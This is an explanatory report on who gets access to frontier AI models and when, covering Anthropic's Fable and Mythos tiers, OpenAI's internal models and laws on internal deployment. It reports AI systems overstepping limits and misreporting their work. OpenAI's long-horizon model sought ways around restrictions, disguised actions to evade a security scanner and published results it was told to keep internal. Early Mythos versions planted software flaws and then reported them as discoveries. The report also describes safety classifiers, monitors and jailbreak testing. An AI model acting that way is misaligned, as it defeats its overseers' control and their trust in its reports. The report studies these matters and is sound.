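# Who gets to use frontier AI models, and when: access from developer staff to the general public

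## What access to a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they rarely give a new one to everybody on the same day or in the same form. Employees use it first. Testers, selected partners and government agencies often come next, then ordinary customers. People who want a comparable model that they can download and run themselves usually wait longest. The companies, and in some cases governments, decide which groups get a model, when, and with what restrictions.

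On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company describes Fable as for all users, although its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists only the plans from Pro upward. Mythos is for security teams and life scientists whom the company has vetted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names the two verification programs through which they apply. Both products cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word.

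The difference lies in the safeguards Anthropic has placed around the model. Suppose a user asks for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. On a Fable account, an older and weaker Claude model answers the request, while on a Mythos account with permission for security work, the new model does.

An access tier is a group of users who get a model at the same time and under the same restrictions. Arranged by their distance from the developer, the main tiers are these:

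- Developer staff use a model while the company is still testing it, and some of them work with versions that lack the usual refusals.
- Invited partners are organizations that the developer picks itself and supplies with a model that the public cannot have, or cannot have yet.
- Verified professionals, such as security researchers, apply to a trusted access program, which loosens restrictions for users once the developer has checked their identity and purpose.
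- Government testers, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models before release, a practice known as pre-deployment testing.
- Defense and intelligence customers use models under government contracts, on terms that the public often cannot read.
- Businesses pay for company-wide plans, or connect the model to their own software and build products on it.
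- The general public uses the developer's ordinary apps from the point of general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model.
- Open-weight users download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on machines of their own choosing.

### The four parts of access

Access to a frontier model can be extensive or very limited, depending on when it began, which safeguards apply, how much of the model the person can run, and how deep the access goes.

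The time gap is how much later one tier gets a model, or an equally capable one, than another. It matters because people with earlier access get a head start in whatever the model is good for. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. The definition includes equally capable models because open-weight users will probably never hold the weights of Mythos. They have to wait until another developer publishes a model that does as well, so the length of their wait depends on which test is used to decide that two models are equal. A release does not close the gap permanently. Anthropic already had a later internal model when the public received Fable 5.2, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

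Safeguards are the refusal training, automatic filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get from a model. The permission gap is the difference in what two tiers can do with the same model because their safeguards differ. It can be almost zero in one field and very wide in another. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the preceding version, 5.1, put Fable's performance on hacking tasks at nearly the level of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, because the filters caught those tasks so consistently.

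Tiers also differ in how much of a model their users can afford, or are allowed, to run, a difference called the compute gap. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are helper programs that each do part of a job. If a thousand of them wrote 100,000 tokens each, the output alone would cost $4,000 at the listed price, as much as 200 months of a $20 subscription. Developers also limit use on cheaper plans. In September 2026, according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's free plan did not include Fable 5.1, Pro subscribers paid for each message from a separate balance, and subscribers to the more expensive Max plan could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Customers can also pay twice the price for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, though with Mythos only verified organizations may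 buy it.

Access varies in depth, which is the aspect outsiders most easily overlook. A person in a chat window types questions and reads answers, and the developer places standing instructions ahead of every conversation. Anthropic found that the instructions on its own chat site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A customer of the programming interface (API) writes the standing instructions and can have software send thousands of requests. Fine-tuning also lets a customer train the model on additional examples, which can change its behavior and weaken its refusals, while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this without the developer's knowledge.

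Some customers can use a frontier model only through a product built for a specific task, and cannot ask the model arbitrary questions. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and proposes repairs, runs on Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* notes that any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without passing the security verification.

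These terms don't include a separate gap for depth of access because its effects appear in the other gaps. A user with the weights, for example, chooses the safeguards and can run the model as much as their hardware allows.

### How one set of weights serves several tiers

Developers apply safeguards at different points, and only some of these can vary from user to user.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests it should decline. This refusal training changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses them. Developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, for research and for measuring what the model could do if misused. Stix and colleagues point out that if a company's internal tools ran on such a version, its staff would have capabilities that no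 customer has.

The system card for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as "sharing identical model weights". If so, the two cannot differ in refusal training. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in another. The second description fits the test results better, since Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

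The two differ mostly in a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic described a two-stage system for security requests to Fable 5.1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic. Whatever it flags as related to hacking goes to a second language model, which was trained for the purpose and takes more compute to run. The system combines both judgments to decide whether to block the conversation. To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and added attacks that its own automated attackers had generated, with extra weight on long tasks in which an AI agent works through many steps.

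Routing sends a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. In most of Anthropic's apps, requests to Fable 5.2 that trigger the security classifiers go to Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology classifiers go to Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. When Anthropic introduced the scheme with Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that an answer from a weaker model is a far better experience than an outright refusal. Routing also creates a tier of access, because Fable customers get only an Opus model for rerouted requests.

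Account monitoring works over a longer period. Someone planning an attack can split it into questions that each look harmless, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time may miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore requires customers, by default, to let it keep their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so that it can search across many requests. Many businesses dislike this. The company is testing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Meanwhile, eligible customers may continue without any retention.

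Classifiers, routing and monitoring are separate from the model's weights, so the developer can switch them on or off for each account. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to vary the safeguards by type of user. Ordinary users of Fable 5 had every classifier switched on. Security partners received the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Biology researchers were to get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Technically, the tiers were settings on one system, and the company could later suspend and restore access to all of it.

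Settings of this kind work only as well as their filters. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests of any kind that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had found none for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them in time. A user who found one would get past the restrictions without applying to any program.

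Some restrictions are built into a model's weights, so no setting can lift them. Help Net Security reports that while training the 5.2 model, Anthropic held back its gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. thezvi adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A customer who wanted the stronger version could not get it through verification.

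### Staged release and structured access

Releasing a model in stages became prominent with GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by present standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release. Selected research partners got the larger versions before the public did, an early example of an invited tier. Staging controlled only when the public got each version, because anyone could then download it, alter it and use it unsupervised.

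In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and sold access through an API. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022), defining it as arranging controlled, arm's-length interactions with an AI system instead of distributing it. He argued that the developer must both restrict how people use the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The second task is very hard when the software runs on the user's own computer, so he thought the approach worked best through the cloud. Fable's classifiers depend on users not having the weights, since anyone who had them could run the model without the classifiers.

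Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, objected to dividing models into "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Toward the fully open end, outsiders can examine more of the system and the developer has less control over it. The gradient describes how a developer releases a system. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 fit it a little less neatly because they share one set of weights, which is now available at several of these levels at once, depending on the user.

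### Why the tiers do not form a ladder

Access has four parts, and one group clearly has better access than another only if its access is at least as good in all four. Many pairs of groups don't meet this condition, so the tiers can't be strictly ranked.

METR's access to Mythos 5.1 was early but restricted. Before the release, METR had API access for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. That was enough for a small number of evaluations, and METR based its assessment primarily on information that Anthropic supplied. A paying customer who arrived weeks later could use Fable 5.1 for as long as they kept paying, but was subject to the classifiers. Open-weight users tend to get access late, and to a somewhat weaker model, but nobody monitors them and nobody can withdraw what they have downloaded. The biologist and the security engineer in Anthropic's June plan cannot be ranked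 by access, because each has permissions that the other lacks.

Developer staff come closest to having the best access in every respect. They get the model first and work beside the people who hold its weights, and the company decides which safeguards apply to them. It is much harder to find out how far a given company uses that freedom. Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and external safeguards speculative because so little was public about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it.

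## Developer staff and the models OpenAI kept in-house in 2026

Internal deployment can mean an engineer asking a new model to fix a bug, or thousands of agents working on one problem for days. Companies rarely describe either, but in 2026 OpenAI spoke publicly about several models that its customers could not use. One misbehaved badly enough that OpenAI temporarily withdrew it from its own staff. Another wrote hundreds of mathematics papers. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship product. Nearly everything outsiders know about these models comes from OpenAI.

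### The long-horizon model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie the same distance apart. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and had given it to staff for limited, monitored use. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, a tendency OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company paused access, retrained the model, built new safeguards and then restored limited access.

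OpenAI does not say which employees, or how many, had access to the model. A few details suggest they were technical staff. The model ran on the company's computing clusters, in spaces belonging to individual employees, and could post to the company's Slack. Its tasks included open research problems and a public contest in training a small language model efficiently.

The new safeguards include a monitor that reviews a whole working session, because steps that each look harmless can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the employee, who makes the final decision and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI's monitor is meant to stop the model from overstepping its instructions, while the classifiers on Claude Fable are mainly meant to stop customers from misusing that model.

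To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed were low-severity. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was.

The public had known since May that the model existed and what it had proved, but did not hear about the pause until OpenAI published its account on 20 July. Staff had regained access to the model several weeks earlier.

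### The model behind the mathematics papers

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on ten research mathematics problems that specialists had set as a challenge, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its later efforts were much larger. On 8 September, the company announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 agents, running on a model the public couldn't use, and that the agents had found a case in which the equations break down. A computer had checked the proof. Whether the equations can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award.

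OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which it had begun releasing five days earlier. It said that training was still under way and that it had kept the model monitored and isolated throughout the 88 hours the agents needed. Some OpenAI staff were therefore already working with a better model than the company's newest product.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, apparently the same one, though the company has not named it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy to tell its models apart. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. These figures do not give a success rate, because OpenAI published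 only the results it considered significant.

The average result took about three hours of the computing power that ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium plan, uses for thinking. A customer could plausibly pay for that much, so for most of these results the staff's advantage was access to the model. The Navier–Stokes proof needed far more. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, more than almost any outside mathematician could get. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to finish first. OpenAI denies this.

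In September, OpenAI said its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but didn't identify them, and mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check. The October release included the papers, summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used. It left out the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

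Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could verify. Outsiders could examine the model's output, but they couldn't run the model to find out what else it was good at. In October, OpenAI said it was working towards a release but gave no date.

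### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026). Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's account of the launch does not mention the mathematics model, and it is unclear whether the two models are related.

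Outsiders knew more about GPT-6.1 than about the other two models, since they knew its name, the decision to cancel its release and a reason for it. They did not learn who inside the company had used it, or for what beyond testing. OpenAI has not disclosed whether employees kept using it after the decision. Cancelling a release doesn't end staff access to a model, and OpenAI was willing to let staff work with another difficult model, the long-horizon one, under supervision.

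There is a case for letting employees use models that customers can't, since employees are fewer and the company can watch them closely and withdraw a model within hours. But a model that exceeds its authority can also do more damage inside the company, where it may be able to reach unpublished code and large computing clusters. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems that autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Because those restrictions concerned training, they indicate little about what employees could do with a finished model.

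### What staff have that customers lack

AI developers' employees have had early access to new models for years. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Mythos before its partners got it in April 2026. Some tools are never released outside the company. Meta used TestGen-LLM, an AI system that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook code.

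Generous access programs for outside researchers do not remove this advantage. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an offer to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models, but those who accepted still couldn't use the models OpenAI was testing on open problems.

Some employees can also work with helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusals. Stix and colleagues say it is normal industry practice to experiment with these models and with base models that have had no refusal training.

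It is less clear how often staff use helpful-only models for everyday work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often use them for research and development because unrestricted models are more valuable there. Their source is OpenAI's report on a joint safety exercise with Anthropic, which is better evidence for testing than for daily use. OpenAI's July account describes the monitoring of the long-horizon model in detail but does not mention whether the model refused harmful requests, and a company could monitor a model strictly or not at all whether or not it refuses them.

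Stix and colleagues expect internal safeguards to be weaker overall, because safeguards often make a model less useful and a company has less to lose when only its employees see the failures. OpenAI's decision to pause the long-horizon model is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since the company restricted its own staff when it could have said nothing. However, it had to add the monitor afterwards, which suggests that the original controls were too weak.

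Employees can also have deeper access to models than the public does. Kwon and Casper point out that some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions, and that internal systems may be able to read private code, change it and start training runs. Stix and colleagues add that some companies appear to let staff fine-tune base models, creating variants that are hard to track. An employee who controls the standing instructions could tell a model to favor the employee's own interests. Such instructions can also affect the public. According to reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, the instructions for Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an order to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

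Finally, employees can use amounts of computing power that few customers could pay for, as the Navier–Stokes project showed. OpenAI has published estimates for particular results, but these do not show how it divides its computers between staff and customers.

### Differences among staff

Developer staff may have different levels of access. In their primer, Stix and colleagues describe how a company could hypothetically give a new model to everyone, possibly including contractors, or only to certain teams or a few leaders. In the narrowest case, the chief executive would have access and the board would not.

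When the whole company has access to a model, more people could misuse it or leak what they learn. Limiting access to a few people makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues in a position to notice what those people are doing with the model. A powerful model that only executives can use is an extreme version of this problem.

Mathematicians employed by OpenAI directed the agents in September, and the long-horizon model went to a limited group. OpenAI has not published the size of that group or its rules for admission. We also don't know whether researchers get models before engineers, whether some projects require a security clearance, or whether executives can use versions that other employees can't. A company might have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a list of people with access to its best model would be useful to spies, but it could still publish the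 rules without the names.

Stix and colleagues recommended written policies on who may use internal models and for what, with levels of access based on need and perhaps on security clearance. They also wanted each company to set up a board and a team to oversee internal use. Companies would test for models that secretly pursue their own goals, share the findings with cleared staff and government agencies before internal use begins, and plan for emergencies with governments. Companies could do most of this without telling the public, so the lack of published policies doesn't prove that none exist. Leading developers have promised to admit outside evaluators, who might be able to find out whether such policies exist.

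### Whether internal use speeds up AI research

Early access is most valuable to a company that uses each new model to help build the next, because its lead could grow each time. Stix and colleagues argue that this would give companies a reason to stop selling their best models, which competitors could use to catch up.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By its count, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work it led.

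The increase is striking, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may apply the same standard as Claude for what counts as leading a task. The company also has a commercial interest in a high figure, although it pointed out the problem with the ratings itself. More importantly, the index measures who leads the work, not how quickly research advances. If Claude runs many extra experiments that people wouldn't have bothered with, its share rises even if the next model arrives no sooner.

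The same goes for figures on code. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI had generated about 90% of the company's code. But writing code is only one part of research, and a team that writes it faster may still have to wait for computers to run its experiments.

During the contest to train a small language model, OpenAI's long-horizon model devised a new schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI calls the improvement significant. OpenAI had told the model to report only inside the company, but the model posted its method publicly, and other contestants began to use it. Six later record-setting entries cite the method, and the number of training steps fell from 3,030 to 2,890 over the series. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

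An internal model had thus made a discovery in AI research that outsiders could test and thought worth copying. The entries included other changes, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from the method, and a trick that works on a small model may not work on a frontier one. The episode still suggests that companies can't always keep the benefits of an internal model to themselves.

The idea that companies would stop selling their best models has proved only partly correct. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing new models during 2026. Stix and colleagues expected secrecy, but OpenAI advertised its unreleased mathematics model. However, OpenAI did have a better model in-house than the one it sold, and competitors could not use it.

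### What companies must report

Writing in January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how AI laws treat internal use. It is often unclear whether a rule covers a model that never leaves the company. Companies usually have to assess a model at set times, but an internal model can change every day. And regulators depend on the company to tell them what it has, because a model without customers produces no complaints, reviews or outside research.

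California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report on a new model when they deploy it. The text reproduced as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so internal use does not count. OpenAI could apparently publish 722 papers by a model without publishing a report on the model, since readers of the papers cannot use it.

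The law also requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would probably qualify on an ordinary reading, but a company could argue that a single research project is not extensive use.

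Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the law also lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The office does not receive the underlying test data and has no independent means of checking the summaries. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so the public does not see them. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers chose this deliberately, by amending an earlier version of the bill that required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models.

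Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Most incidents count as critical only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. The law counts a single event as catastrophic if it contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can meet the definition without causing harm, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised some of its actions to get past a security scanner. It is not public whether the company thought this met the definition, and the state would not have to release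 a report if there was one.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). After amendments, it closely resembles the California law and has the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers will have to send the regulator summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose an alternative schedule, but New York requires the regulator to agree to it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

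Kwon and Casper identify other differences. New York will require large developers to register and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state will learn from the register which companies the law covers, but not which models they use internally. New York also lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers. That protection could matter a great deal, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has misdescribed an internal model.

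Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Act can cover internal use, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that a company could use this exemption for a model that helps it develop commercial products. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

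The code's most detailed document, the Model Report, is due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, European regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. But they also cite a passage in the Act that counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If this applies to internal systems, as they suggest, the duty to write a Model Report might too. That is hard to reconcile with their first conclusion, and they acknowledge that key boundaries in the Act remain untested.

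They discuss two ways a law could determine when internal use triggers legal duties. The duties could depend on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or has given it access to sensitive systems. This test would be closely related to the risk, but regulators would need the company's honest account to apply it. Or the duties could apply once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a threshold, which is easier to measure. Such a threshold would probably have covered the 10,000 agents in September, but it could easily miss a few employees using a helpful-only model for something dangerous.

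## Invited partners and Anthropic's Claude Mythos

Anthropic's staff got the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the system card that the company published on 7 April. The same day the card came out, Anthropic opened the model to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. Staff therefore had it six weeks before most partners, although a few outside organizations had already taken part in a small pilot.

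### Six weeks inside the company

Anthropic used to let employees work with a new model as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much stronger than its predecessors that, for the first time, the company kept a model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group examined it. The group ran about a dozen checks in parallel, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. It refused, and the reviewers found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own. Research leaders then lifted the block.

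Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most worrying behaviors, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. The monitoring also showed that early versions asked to find flaws in software occasionally planted one and then reported it as a discovery. Clear dishonesty of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, and Anthropic saw no clear case of it in the final version.

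Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back from the public mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Its own safety policy did not require the restriction. Partners had to agree to use the model only for security work. They couldn't use it for research or general software engineering, although it was also much better at these than earlier models. Anthropic's staff, meanwhile, used it widely in their own work.

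### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 unlisted organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

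Fortune reported in March, before the launch, that Anthropic was testing the model, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026).

Organizations outside the first group soon began asking to join. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in mid-April that British financial institutions would get access within a week, according to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that three Indian payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, were pressing Anthropic for access so they could check their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that by early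 June, organizations had been lobbying for a place for two months.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organizations are based in more than 15 countries and come largely from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were vendors whose code other organizations rely on.

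Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it arrived at that figure. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but RTTNews listed Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the Financial Times' list of countries, which came from a source: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, eight countries in continental Europe,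 India, Japan and South Korea.

None of the countries on that list is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, though the list may be incomplete. The criterion also disadvantages smaller organizations everywhere. A regional hospital that runs its own badly maintained software may be in far more danger than Apple, but an attack on it would not affect 100 million people. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Two hundred members are at most about one in a thousand of them.

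Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were offering organizations without access to Mythos, such as European banks, their own alternatives to it.

### Three tiers in one program

In August, Anthropic began extending the benefits of Mythos to people who could not use the model directly. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that returns only a patch or an alert gives that user much less to exploit. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into its code scanner, Claude Security, and invited security companies to build the model into their own products.

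Direct access widened on 6 October. Until then, a separate Cyber Verification Program had loosened the filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of the program, which includes Project Glasswing and has three tiers, all with access to Mythos. The table follows Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of 2 December. Penetration testing, or pen testing, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a red team is a group that does such testing.

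| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Pen-testing firms and in-house red teams | Organizations authorized to test critical systems |
| What it permits | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized attacks, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers |
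| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The lowest tier is easier to get into than the program was in April. An independent researcher with a Pro subscription can apply by showing a passport or other photo ID, possibly taking a live selfie, and describing their work. Organizations must also supply registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Pro subscribers can use Mythos only with extra usage credits. Six months earlier, individuals could not apply to Project Glasswing.

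Red Team applicants have to prove that they do red teaming professionally. A testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has a recent report, contract or client reference. Organizations must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. High demand has pushed reviews past the two-week target.

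Red Team users still can't deploy ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. The filters also stop them from testing high-risk safety systems. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage. Membership covers work on an organization's own systems, and a company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers clients using the model.

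For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic does not name the agency or say whether it can veto an application. In an October version of the help page, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to increase the number of eligible organizations in the US and abroad, which suggests that officials influence who is eligible as well as individual decisions.

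The same version listed reasons Anthropic might turn an organization down. Anthropic considered whether local law could force a member to hand over its access, and whether someone might divert the capabilities to another use. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This seems slightly at odds with the reports that NATO had joined in June, unless Anthropic was thinking mostly of contractors. The list was no longer on the page by 2 December, and it is unclear whether the company still applies it.

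Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new review for the models they were already using. A power company that Anthropic picked in June therefore got Specialized Access, but one that applies now will usually get Defense Access, because running critical infrastructure is no longer enough to qualify for the top tier.

### Fifty attempts at each level

Anthropic compared the access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts under each tier's safeguards, five per challenge. Help Net Security reports that without membership, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

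The model was the same each time, so almost all of the difference between 0 and 34 comes from what users were permitted to do. Ordinary customers can buy Opus 5.5, which Anthropic in October called its most capable cyber model yet, but for subscribers outside the program it scored 0 on this test.

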